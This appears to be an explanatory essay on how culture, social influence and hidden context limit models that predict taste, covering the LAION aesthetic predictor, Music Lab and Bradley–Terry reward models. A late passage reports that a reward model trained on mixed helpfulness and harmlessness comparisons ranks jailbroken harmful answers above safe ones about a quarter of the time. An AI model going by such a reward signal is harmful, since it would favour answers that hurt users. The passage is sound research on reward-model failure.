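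The study can't show that music is the cause, because villagers who know more hymns also tend to have more schooling and more contact with towns. McPherson-McNato and colleagues chose a broad index because they doubted that a survey could measure exposure to Western music accurately. But there is some historical support for the musical explanation. *Is Harmonicity a Misnomer for Cultural Familiarity in Consonance Preferences?* (2022) gives the example of the major third, which has a simple ratio but came to be considered consonant in Western music only over time. The ratio stayed the same, so it can't explain this change in opinion.

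The automatic response to roughness may be more widely shared. Armitage, Lahdelma and colleagues (2023), in *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals*, tested expert singers of Sutartinės, Lithuanian songs whose parts clash and beat against each other. The singers' automatic responses to a rough interval did not differ from those of the other groups, including English-speaking musicians, but conscious ratings depended on culture. A model trained on other groups' conscious ratings would learn a weight for roughness that may not hold for these singers, even if their automatic responses are the same.

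### One beauty score for all pictures

AI developers have applied one predictor of visual taste, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, to billions of pictures. It scores images from 1 to 10 for how much people would like them. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher who founded the non-profit organisation LAION, made it in 2022. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined who had supplied the ratings it was trained on and how it scored art from different cultures.

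The predictor learned from three collections:

| Source of the images | Images | Who rated them | Typical ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography contests on an English-language website, 2002–2012 | 255,530 | Members of the website | 201 |
| Pictures made by an early image generator | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| Logos and other images from the web | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

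In the second collection, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings. Schuhmann decided how to combine the three collections partly by what looked best to him. Contest members had also judged how well each photograph suited a theme, and photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor was trained on the average scores without the themes, so it may have learned to rate frightening pictures as less beautiful.

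Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a threshold that image-generation research commonly uses for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Eleven of the museum's 19 departments had no images that scored this high, including those for Egyptian, Islamic, ancient West Asian, and Greek and Roman art, and the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

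They also scored 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art, mainly Western work from the 1850s to the 1950s. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that passed. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings passed, and only one of 762 Picassos did. But 376 of 384 pictures by Antoine Blanchard and Edouard Cortès, two painters of French city scenes, passed. If all of these count as cityscapes, only about 4% of other artists' cityscapes passed, roughly the same rate as for landscapes.

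### Cultural bias, or high scores for flat, realistic pictures?

Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor judges art by white, Western tastes. They also mention another possible explanation, which is that it gives high scores to flat pictures of recognisable things, whatever culture they come from. Their figures for the museum's departments help to separate the two:

| Department | Images | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more | Number scoring 6.5 or more |
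|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21% | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8% | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4% | 60 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 0.7% | 13 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% | 0 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% | 0 |

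The median score is 4.72 for European sculpture and 4.71 for African and Oceanian art, which suggests that culture is not the main influence on the scores. Greek and Roman art, which Western critics have admired for centuries, has the lowest median. No African or Oceanian work scores above 6.5, but this is weak evidence of a cultural effect. At the rate for European sculpture (one image in 37,709), a department of 6,191 images would be expected to have only about 0.16 above that threshold.

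The scores are for photographs of the objects rather than the objects themselves. A museum usually photographs a bowl to record what it looks like, and members of a photography contest could reasonably score that photograph low without disliking the bowl. The explanation based on flat, realistic pictures therefore accounts for most of the pattern in the museum's collection, and for the low scores of Picasso and abstract art.

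Flatness and landscape subjects may not fully explain the high scores of Japanese prints. Sixty images from the Asian Art department passed, the same as the number of Japanese prints that passed. If these are the same images, no Chinese or Korean painting from that department passed, although many such paintings are flat and show landscapes. Hokusai and Hiroshige, who have long been famous in the West, made 55 of the 60 prints. Taylor and colleagues attribute the high scores of Japanese art to the West's long fascination with it. They may be right, but an explanation that fits both high and low scores for non-Western art is hard to test.

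A better test would compare similar kinds of picture, such as Persian miniatures, Chinese landscapes and European landscapes, and ask people from each region to rate them. Taylor and colleagues didn't collect new ratings, so they can't show that people in Cairo or Lagos would have scored the museum's collection differently. The raters' nationalities are also partly guessed from the language of the website and from notes by the person who collected the second set.

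The two explanations also overlap, because the raters may have learned to value realism from their own culture. The distinction still matters for improving the predictor. It needs raters from more countries if the problem is who supplied the ratings, but new raters looking at the same images wouldn't make up for a shortage of good training photographs of carvings and textiles.

### From a score to a filter

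Whatever their cause, the low scores can affect what an image generator learns to make. LAION scored 5.86 billion captioned images and released the roughly 1.2 billion that had English captions and scored at least 4.5. It also released smaller collections with higher thresholds, including one of about 625,000 images that scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on images from this dataset, and researchers often use the smallest collection to adjust generators further. A generator learns to imitate its training images, and filtering leaves it fewer examples of the kinds of images that score low.

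A threshold can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in how many images pass. The median for European paintings is one point higher than for European sculpture, but a painting is over 600 times as likely to score 6 or more. The effect depends on the threshold: at 4.5, more than half of the images would pass in 17 of the museum's 19 departments, whereas at 6.5 hardly anything but paintings, prints and photographs would remain. If a model scores one kind of art uniformly too low, rankings within that kind are unaffected, but a developer who applies one threshold to everything can exclude that kind entirely.

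The filter also changes which people appear in the data. Among the images that LAION released, those with captions mentioning women were more likely than average to score 6.5 or more, while those mentioning men or gay people were less likely. Images with captions mentioning Asian or African people scored that high more often than those with captions mentioning Europeans. This doesn't fit a simple preference for Western subjects, although people may rarely write "European" in a caption.

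Taylor and colleagues did not train generators with and without the filter, so the size of its effect on generated pictures is unknown. They also can't tell how many current generators depend on it, because companies now reveal little about their training data. But researchers do use the same predictor to judge generated pictures. A generator that makes convincing oil paintings of Paris but poor African carvings could score very well, since the predictor gives high scores to the paintings and low scores even to photographs of real carvings.

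## What do predictors miss when people follow others or signal to them?

Seeing what other people choose can change someone's own choice within seconds, whereas the culture she grows up in shapes her tastes over years. She may be following others (social influence) or trying to tell them something about herself (social signalling). Following others can be sensible when they may know more than she does, and *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a busy restaurant in an unfamiliar city. One way to separate social influence from signalling is to ask what she would do if nobody could see her choice. A diner who trusts the crowd would still pick the busy restaurant, but one who wants to be seen there might not.

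People who follow others or signal to them are responding to more than the object they are judging. The online beer reviewers could have been following each other's opinions, showing off their knowledge of cult breweries, or both, but the beer's chemistry would have been the same in each case.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Hit songs are many times more successful than the average song, which suggests that they are much better, yet experts often fail to pick them in advance. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested whether social influence could explain both facts. They built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

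The site assigned each visitor to a group at random. About a fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split among eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

The experiment ran twice, with different visitors each time. The first time, the site showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second time, it showed them in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top in the eight worlds. Each world had about 700 people.

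A song's market share is its fraction of all the downloads in its world, so the average share is 1/48, or about 2.1%. The researchers measured how unpredictable success was by taking the average difference in a song's share between two worlds. Some difference would arise by chance, so they also split the people who saw no counts into two random halves and compared those. They measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same share and close to 1 when one song has nearly all the downloads. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the results:

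| Measure | First experiment (random order) | Second experiment (sorted by downloads) |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality without counts | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Inequality with counts | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Difference in share without counts | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Difference in share with counts | 0.8 points | 1.27 points |

In the second experiment, a song's share differed between two worlds by an average of 1.27 percentage points, about 60% of the average song's share. Chance alone produced a difference about a third as large. Watts, quoted in Cornell Alumni Magazine, said one song came first in one world and fortieth in another. Quality still mattered. The songs that did best without counts never did very badly in the eight worlds, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

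### What this means for a model of the songs

A model that uses only the songs must predict the same share for a song in every world. If a song gets 2% in one world and 5% in another, the model's two errors must add up to at least three points, whatever it predicts. Its average error is therefore at least half the average difference between worlds. In the second experiment, that minimum is about 0.64 points, or 30% of the average song's share. Information about the listeners wouldn't help much, because random assignment made the eight groups alike.

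More data usually reduces such errors, but only if people choose independently. Krumme and colleagues simulated the second experiment with 100,000 listens instead of 2,500. The average difference between worlds fell to 0.005 points without counts but was still 0.83 points with them, because chance early choices had affected everyone who came later.

Within each Music Lab world, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than when people chose alone. Anyone who saw only one world, as the music industry does, would have concluded that listeners largely agreed about which songs were good. Salganik and colleagues point out that success then seems predictable in retrospect. A model trained on the hits of one world could learn the features those songs happened to share, then fail in another world with the same songs.

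### Did people like the popular songs more?

People may have tried the popular songs more often without liking them any better. Krumme and colleagues describe each decision in two steps. First, a listener chooses a song to try, with a probability proportional to

position × (α × appeal of the title + downloads so far)

The listener then downloads the song with a probability that depends only on the song. Position measures how often people click on the part of the screen where the song appears. Appeal is the song's share of listens among people who saw no counts. α is the number of downloads it takes for the counts to matter as much as the titles. Its best fit was 900 for the first experiment and 200 for the second. Since each world had about 1,000 downloads, the counts began to matter more than the titles near the end of the first experiment but about a fifth of the way through the second.

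This model reproduces the second experiment closely, with an inequality of 0.52 compared with the actual 0.51, and a difference between worlds of 1.2 points compared with 1.27. Krumme and colleagues conclude that the counts affected which songs people tried but not what they thought of them. One of their arguments is weak because it relies on people who saw no counts. Among those people, songs with appealing titles were no more likely than others to be downloaded after a listen, but this can't show what the counts do.

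Salganik and colleagues' published totals provide better support. In the first experiment, 30.2% of listens led to a download among people who saw counts and 29.3% among people who didn't. In the second, the figures were 40.1% and 38.8%. The counts could still have raised the download rate for popular songs and lowered it for unpopular ones, which wouldn't show up in the totals.

At least half of the visitors listened to no more than one song, so they had no chance to like or dislike the rest. Downloads therefore seem to measure attention as well as liking. A model trained on downloads alone can't distinguish a song that people disliked from one that they never played.

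### One random vote

In another experiment, other people's opinions seem to have changed the ratings themselves. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor experimented on 101,281 comments on a news website similar to Reddit. As soon as someone posted a comment, the researchers randomly gave it one positive vote, one negative vote or no vote.

According to MIT News, the next reader was 32% more likely to vote for a comment with a false positive vote than for one with no false vote. After five months, the ratings of comments given a false positive vote were 25% higher on average. A false negative vote attracted more negative votes, but other readers corrected it with positive ones, and the two effects cancelled out. False positive votes raised later ratings for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT or general news.

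The false votes might have attracted a different kind of voter instead of changing anyone's opinion. Taylor (2013), one of the researchers, explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that they checked this by following the same users over time. They found little evidence that positive votes brought out only people who vote positively. The same groups of users gave a larger proportion of positive votes, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions.

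Because the researchers assigned the votes at random, the votes would only add noise to the training data of a model that reads just the text of the comments. Ordinary first votes are not random. If well-connected users get early votes from their friends and also tend to write short, confident comments, the model will attribute the effect of those votes to the writing style. The same omitted-variable bias can make a beer's chemistry seem to explain its prestige.

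### Can a computer recognise a hit?

Researchers have tried for two decades to predict hits from recordings. *Dance Hit Song Prediction* (Herremans, Martens and Sörensen, 2019) describes the early disagreement. A 2005 study reported promising results, but it had audio and lyrics for only 91 songs. In 2008, Pachet and Roy tried to sort songs into low, medium and high popularity, using acoustic measurements and labels supplied by people. They couldn't build an accurate model, and said in their title that hit song science was "not yet a science". Ni and colleagues disagreed in 2011, with a model that could distinguish songs that reached the top five in the UK from songs that reached only positions 30 to 40.

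Leaving out the songs between the hits and the non-hits made the two groups easier to tell apart. The choice of non-hits also affects what a model learns. A model trained to distinguish dance hits from songs of every kind might learn to recognise dance music instead of hits, so Herremans and colleagues compared top-ten dance songs with lower-ranked songs from the same chart.

A similar experiment in *Hit song prediction based on early adopter data and audio features* (Herremans and Bergmans, 2017) shows how much the audio contributes. It compared Belgian dance hits with songs that music experts had expected to succeed but that never reached the chart. The paper reports the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random hit a higher score than a random non-hit. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

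| Information given to the model | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Audio only | 0.64 |
| Audio and ready-made scores such as "hotness" | 0.77 |
| Which users of a music website had played the song | 0.79 |

The ready-made scores may already have contained information about which songs were hits. The model of users' listening looks for early adopters, people who tend to play future hits before they reach the chart. Its score is less certain than it seems, because three of the five methods did no better than chance with this data. The data also had a separate row for each song in each week, so the same song may have been in both the training and test data.

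Some newer results look much better. *Beyond the Hook* (Mountzouris, 2025) predicted with about 90% accuracy whether each of 7,180 songs had entered the main American chart, where guessing would give 50%. By far the strongest predictor was Spotify's popularity score, which reflects recent streams. The songs date back to 1985, so many may have a high score because they were once in the chart. Hits and other songs overlapped heavily on most musical features. The clearest exception was that hits nearly always had vocals.

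Accuracy can also mislead when hits are rare. Mountzouris describes an earlier study with 254 hits among 7,556 songs, in which a model using audio was right 96.5% of the time, slightly less than the 96.6% it would have achieved by calling every song a non-hit.

### Songs without famous singers

AI-generated music makes it possible to study popularity without famous performers or record companies. Husain and Herremans (2026), in *APEX*, trained a model on about 211,000 songs from the AI music services Suno and Udio. On new songs, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.35 with a score based on streams and 0.41 with one based on likes, so they explained about 12% and 17% of the variation. These songs had no famous performers, so performers' fame can't be the only reason that audio predicts success poorly.

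Social influence can't be the only other reason the predictions fall short. Husain and Herremans also used the model's scores to predict which of two songs, made from the same instructions, a person would prefer. The best AUC was 0.64, although this task doesn't depend on how a song spreads through a crowd. Some of the shortfall probably comes from private taste, and some from the model itself.

*Predicting Audio Popularity* (El Hadi, Elbari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict downloads and average ratings for about 18,000 pieces of music on Freesound, a website for sharing recordings. The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect model. Descriptive data such as tags, upload dates and the uploader's activity predicted downloads better than the website's acoustic measurements did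 (0.74 against 0.66). The acoustic measurements predicted average ratings better than the descriptive data did (0.64 against 0.51). Sound effects showed the same pattern.

This is consistent with Krumme and colleagues' suggestion about Music Lab that people use descriptions to decide what to try, then judge it by how it sounds. But two other sets of acoustic measurements predicted the music ratings worse than the descriptive data did. Also, one of the four rating categories was "no ratings", so some of the score comes from predicting whether anyone had rated the recording.

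### Friends who listen first

If songs spread between people, information about those people should improve predictions. Reisz, Servedio and Thurner (2022) tested this in *To what extent homophily and influencer networks explain song popularity* on Last.fm, a website where users can see what their friends play. They tried to predict from each song's first 200 plays whether it would reach 1,000 plays in a month, as about 1% of songs do.

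The basic model used the popularity of the artist and genre, and the timing of the early plays. It had no audio features, so the experiment doesn't compare social information with sound. The fuller model added the early listeners' friendships and influence. A user's influence score rose each time a friend played a song for the first time within hours of the user playing it.

This raised the model's precision, the share of predicted hits that became hits, from 0.14 to 0.21. Its recall, the share of hits that it predicted, fell from 0.70 to 0.60. For every 100 hits, the basic model would find 70 and produce about 430 false alarms, while the fuller model would find 60 and produce about 226. Part of the gain in precision may come from the fuller model predicting fewer hits, which usually raises precision and lowers recall.

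The influence score also doesn't prove influence. Friends on Last.fm had much more similar tastes than random pairs of users, so two friends may play a new song on the same day because they both follow the band. In the journal version, *Quantifying the impact of homophily and influencer networks on song popularity prediction* (2024), the researchers counted about a third of first plays as influenced by friends, and they say they didn't try to separate influence from similar taste. This may not matter for prediction, but it would matter to a record company that paid popular users to play its songs, because the money would be wasted if those users' friends only happened to like the same music.

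### Choosing something for what it tells others

Social influence usually makes popular things more attractive, but signalling can make them less so. The idea of signalling goes back to Veblen's *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), about people who buy expensive things to display their wealth, and Bourdieu's *Distinction* (1979), about how taste marks social class.

To measure signalling, researchers have to keep the product's other benefits the same. Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues did this in *Status Goods* (2018) with an Indonesian bank that sold platinum credit cards to high-income customers. The bank offered some customers the platinum card and others a plain card with identical benefits. Demand for the platinum card was much higher. Both groups knew their card's benefits, so they didn't have to infer its quality, as wine buyers may do from a high price. Customers were also more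 likely to use platinum cards in social settings, which suggests that they wanted other people to see the cards.

People can also give something up because of what it signals. *Who Drives Divergence?* (Berger and Heath, 2008) describes students who stopped wearing a wristband after members of a "geeky", academically focused dormitory next door started wearing it. The wristband hadn't changed, but people who wore it could now be mistaken for one of the geeks.

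To predict this, a model would need data on which group each wearer belonged to and how the groups regarded each other, not just on how many people owned the product. The students had been happy to wear the wristband while their own friends wore it. Signalling should matter less for things that nobody else sees, such as washing-up liquid.

People may also signal when they answer questions. In a survey for Music Lab, about 14% of participants said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had invented, and another 2% said they knew it well. Some may have confused it with a real band, but Salganik and colleagues think many wanted to give a good impression. A model trained on such answers would partly learn what people want others to believe about them.

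### A recommendation that spoils its own prediction

Suppose that people like a jacket less as more people wear it:

appeal = 9 − 10 × share of people wearing it

When 10% of people wear the jacket, its appeal is 8 out of 10. A recommender trained on these early ratings predicts an appeal of 8 and promotes the jacket widely. Suppose that the share of people who wear it next season is the predicted appeal divided by 20. The prediction of 8 then leads 40% of people to wear the jacket, and its appeal falls to 5. If the company retrains the recommender on the latest ratings each season, this happens:

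| Season | Predicted appeal | Share wearing it | Actual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 40% | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 25% | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 32.5% | 5.75 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 28.75% | 6.125 |

The predictions settle at 6, where 30% of people wear the jacket and its actual appeal is also 6. But retraining doesn't always work. If the appeal were 10 − 20 × share, the early ratings would still be 8. A prediction of 8 would then reduce the appeal to 2, and a prediction of 2 would bring it back to 8. Retraining on the latest ratings would repeat this cycle forever and never reach the correct prediction, 5.

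A column for the share of people wearing the jacket would let a model learn that popularity lowers the jacket's appeal. But to predict next season's appeal, the model would need next season's share, which depends on the prediction. Computer scientists call predictions that affect what they predict performative. A missing input such as the drinker's country in a beer model is easier to supply, because someone can look it up and it stays the same whatever the model predicts.

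In principle, a programmer can solve this by finding a prediction that stays true after people act on it. In the first example, that means solving x = 9 − 10 × (x/20), which gives 6. This requires knowing how people respond to recommendations as well as to jackets.

Even then, accuracy alone doesn't determine what to recommend, because how much people like the jacket depends on how many people have it. A recommender that shows the jacket to only a few people, keeps the share of people who have it at 10% and predicts an appeal of 8 is just as accurate as one that lets the share rise to 30% and predicts 6. Someone still has to decide how many people should have the jacket.

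Producers can also change which features help a song succeed. *Musical trends and predictability of success in contemporary songs* (Interiano, Kazemi and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier research on the American charts, which found that songs too similar to others have more difficulty climbing, with exceptions for unusually distinctive songs. If many record companies used the same predictor to choose releases, they might produce so many similar songs that the favoured features stopped being an advantage.

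### When a wrong prediction comes true

Social influence can also make a prediction come true. If a recommender promotes one of two equally good songs, more people will play it, and the next round of data will seem to confirm that it was better. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* points out that websites often use measures such as download counts as a proxy for quality when deciding what to recommend. Reisz and colleagues acknowledge that predictions of popularity may be partly self-fulfilling, since people tend to reproduce the popularity a website shows them even when someone has altered the figures.

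This error is harder to notice than the one with the jacket. The jacket's seller would see its ratings fall and realize the prediction was wrong, but the song's success would look like evidence that the model is good. Testing the model on new data wouldn't reveal the problem if the data came from people who had received the recommendation.

Music Lab suggests that a better test would keep some people in a separate group that sees neither the recommendations nor the resulting play counts. This is fairly easy for songs that people download at home but harder for a jacket. People who never received the recommendation will still see others wearing the jacket in the street, so the comparison group might have to live in a different town.

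## What does a preference model learn when context is missing from its data?

Someone who drinks plain beer on her own may buy a prestigious one for guests. A shop's records list both purchases but usually not the occasions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call information hidden context when it affects people's choices but is missing from the data a model learns from. They proved that when context is hidden, the standard way of learning from choices ranks options by how often they win comparisons, which can differ greatly from ranking them by how much people value them on average.

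### From scores to choices

The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every option a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and if it scores 5 points higher, to 99.3%. Under this formula, people usually pick the option they value more, but they make mistakes more often when the two are close in value.

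AI developers use this formula to train a reward model, which is a neural network that scores answers. People choose between two answers to the same question, and the developers adjust the network to make those choices as probable as possible under the formula. The developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences, and warns against reading the scores as absolute amounts of value. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to one question wouldn't change any prediction. The differences are also limited as a measure of value, because they reflect how consistently people choose, which isn't the same as how much they care. Nearly everybody would take a free biscuit over nothing, so the biscuit would get a much higher score even though the choice matters very little.

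### Why the ranking follows the number of wins

An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other options.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda counts. They assume unlimited data, a finite set of options with every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give each option any score. They also allow a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best solution. The hidden context can be almost anything, including who is choosing, her mood, her instructions or a mistake she tends to make.

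The proof relies on the fact that no small change to the best-fitting scores can improve the fit. For the Bradley–Terry model without the penalty, this means that each option's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. Suppose A has won more often than B but has a score no higher than B's. Then the model gives A no better a chance than B against any third option, and at most an even chance against B. A's predicted wins therefore can't exceed B's, although its actual wins do, so these can't be the best-fitting scores. The penalty changes the equation slightly but doesn't affect the argument.

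The proof uses only the win rates. How strongly anyone preferred the winner never enters it.

### Two beers and two occasions

Suppose that a drinker makes 60% of her choices alone and 40% with guests, and that on each occasion she chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The model sees which beer she chose but not the occasion:

| Occasion | Value of plain beer | Value of prestigious beer | True chance of choosing plain | Model's prediction |
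|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (60%) | 5 | 0 | 99.3% | 59.6% |
| With guests (40%) | 0 | 20 | about 0% | 59.6% |
| Average | 3 | 8 | 59.6% | 59.6% |

The plain beer wins 0.6 × 99.3%, or 59.6%, of the comparisons, so the model ranks it first. But on average, the prestigious beer is worth 8 to her and the plain one only 3. If she asked a program with this model to stock her fridge with a single beer, it would wrongly pick the plain one.

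The prediction of 59.6% is also badly wrong on both occasions, but an ordinary test wouldn't show this. In new data with the same mixture of occasions, she would choose the plain beer 59.6% of the time, as predicted. The test would show the error only if the mixture changed, for example because she started having guests every night.

A model trained on ratings would do better here. If she could rate each beer on a consistent scale, a program that minimizes squared error would learn the averages, 3 and 8. Comparisons don't record how strongly she prefers one beer to another, because a beer that is 20 points better wins just as surely as one that is 10 points better.

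Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count equals its average percentile, which is the share of options it beats in each context, averaged over contexts. Percentiles compress extreme values, so a few strong preferences affect the Borda count less than they would affect an average of utilities.

They illustrate this with a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The information matters a great deal to the minority who need the money. Training on comparisons would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though mentioning it gives users higher utility on average.

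Compressing strong preferences isn't always a mistake, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Averaging utilities also requires a common scale. A drinker can perhaps compare how much she enjoys a drink alone and in company, but it's much harder to say whether a utility of 20 for one person is worth twice a utility of 10 for another.

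The two rankings agree when hidden context affects every option in the same way. More precisely, each option's deviations from its average must be independent of the others', have the same distribution, and satisfy a mild condition that most common kinds of noise meet. Random lapses of attention might meet these conditions, but the arrival of guests doesn't, because it lowers the value of one beer and raises the value of the other.

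Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem with a simulation in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number, while an option of 0.8 or more was worth either double its number or nothing, with equal probability, so each option's average utility equaled its number. Option 1 had the highest average utility, but its Borda count only matched that of option 0.45, because it lost to nearly every other option half the time. The scores the program learned closely followed the Borda counts.

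### When a third option changes the winner

Since the drinker chose the prestigious beer less than half of the time, one might think that the trouble arises only when the majority prefers the option with the lower average. Siththaranjan and colleagues disproved this with an example that also works for three beers and three groups of drinkers:

| | Beer A | Beer B | Beer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of drinkers | 10 | 3 | 2 |
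| Value to 30% of drinkers | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of drinkers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Beer A has the highest average, and 60% of drinkers prefer it to each of the others. The model still ranks B first because 90% of drinkers prefer B to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can rank another option above one that wins every head-to-head comparison.

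If C had not been an option, A would have won. Likewise, the ranking of two chatbot answers can depend on which other answers the developer included in the comparisons, even if nobody wants them. Raters can also exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If slightly more than a sixth of the people who like A best falsely said they preferred C to B, A would come first.

No set of scores can reproduce these choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply. A beats B with odds of 1.5 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 9 to 1, so A should beat C with odds of 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time. It actually does so 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores are a compromise:

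| Comparison | True share | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |

The model gets each beer's total number of wins right, as the proof requires, but every individual prediction is off by 14 points. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that training always finds the closest compromise of this kind, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probabilities.

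The same can happen with moral judgments. *AllotNet* (2026), which proposes a model of how people think humanitarian aid should be shared out, argues that fitting a single set of scores to judgments from many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. Its further claim that Borda count can rank a "dominated" option first is wrong if "dominated" means that everyone prefers some particular alternative. Anyone who prefers the dominated option to a third one must also prefer the alternative to that third one, so the alternative wins at least as often. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) includes a lemma of this kind for pairs that are ranked consistently. Hidden context distorts the ranking only where preferences differ between people or occasions.

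### What a 60–40 split can mean

A different formula would not recover average utility from the same data. Suppose the prestigious beer is worth 6 with guests instead of 20. Its average value falls to 2.4, below the plain beer's 3, so the correct ranking reverses. But the plain beer's share of choices barely changes, from 59.6% to 59.7%. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which two such cases produce exactly the same choices, which proves that no method can always recover average utilities from comparisons alone, however many it has.

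A drinker who was nearly indifferent between the two beers on every occasion would also choose the plain one about 60% of the time. A crowd in which 60% of people always drank plain beer would produce the same split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when pairwise data can show whether a split comes from lasting differences between people, from forced choices between options they like almost equally, or from both.

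Asking people to choose among more options can sometimes help. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices can't reveal how people's preferences for different options are correlated, but that choices of the best of three can. Suppose half of a crowd ranks three beers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. But when asked to pick their favourite of the three, nobody in the divided crowd picks B, while a third of the random choosers do.

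*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao et al., 2025) proves that when groups have different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry model has a minimum error that neither a bigger network nor more data can remove. This minimum grows as the groups' average choices move further apart. In the example of the two beers, the model's average loss is 0.97 bits per choice, hardly better than the 1 bit of a coin toss. A model given the occasion would have an average loss of only 0.03 bits.

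### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

Reward models don't meet the theorem's assumptions exactly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that developers have comparisons for only a few of the possible answers, and the network has to use one set of weights for many questions. Reward models may therefore follow Borda count only loosely.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for effects of hidden context in a public dataset from Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, people were told to pick the more helpful and honest of two answers. For the other half, they were told to pick the less harmful one. The combined data given to a reward model don't include these instructions, so they are hidden context.

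The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often the models gave the higher score to the answer people judged more helpful on harmless questions.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
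|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer about a quarter of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to Borda count, since a jailbroken answer's wins on helpfulness can outweigh its losses on harmlessness. The figures fit that explanation but don't rule out others, because most ways of combining the helpfulness and harmlessness data would give a result between those from each half alone.

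More direct evidence comes from a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one. The researchers used the width of these ranges to calculate how much of the variation in value the visible text accounts for. In one version of the model, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. Mixing the instructions therefore had a measurable effect, even though the researchers didn't tell the model which instruction each comparison followed. When they scored each answer near the bottom of its range, another version preferred the harmful answer only 13.4% of the time, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

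### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Even if the shop started recording the occasion and a program could then predict perfectly which beer the drinker would buy, its predictions wouldn't show whether she wants the prestigious beer when guests come. She may enjoy impressing them, or she may prefer the plain beer and give in to pressure that she later resents.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They divide a person into a reward function R, which gives the value of each action to her, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes:

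behaviour = p(R)

An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone rules out no account of what she wants. Even these absurd explanations fit everything that she does:

- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants at each moment is to do exactly what she does.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.
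- She wants the opposite of what she does, and is perfectly bad at getting it.

More observations can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

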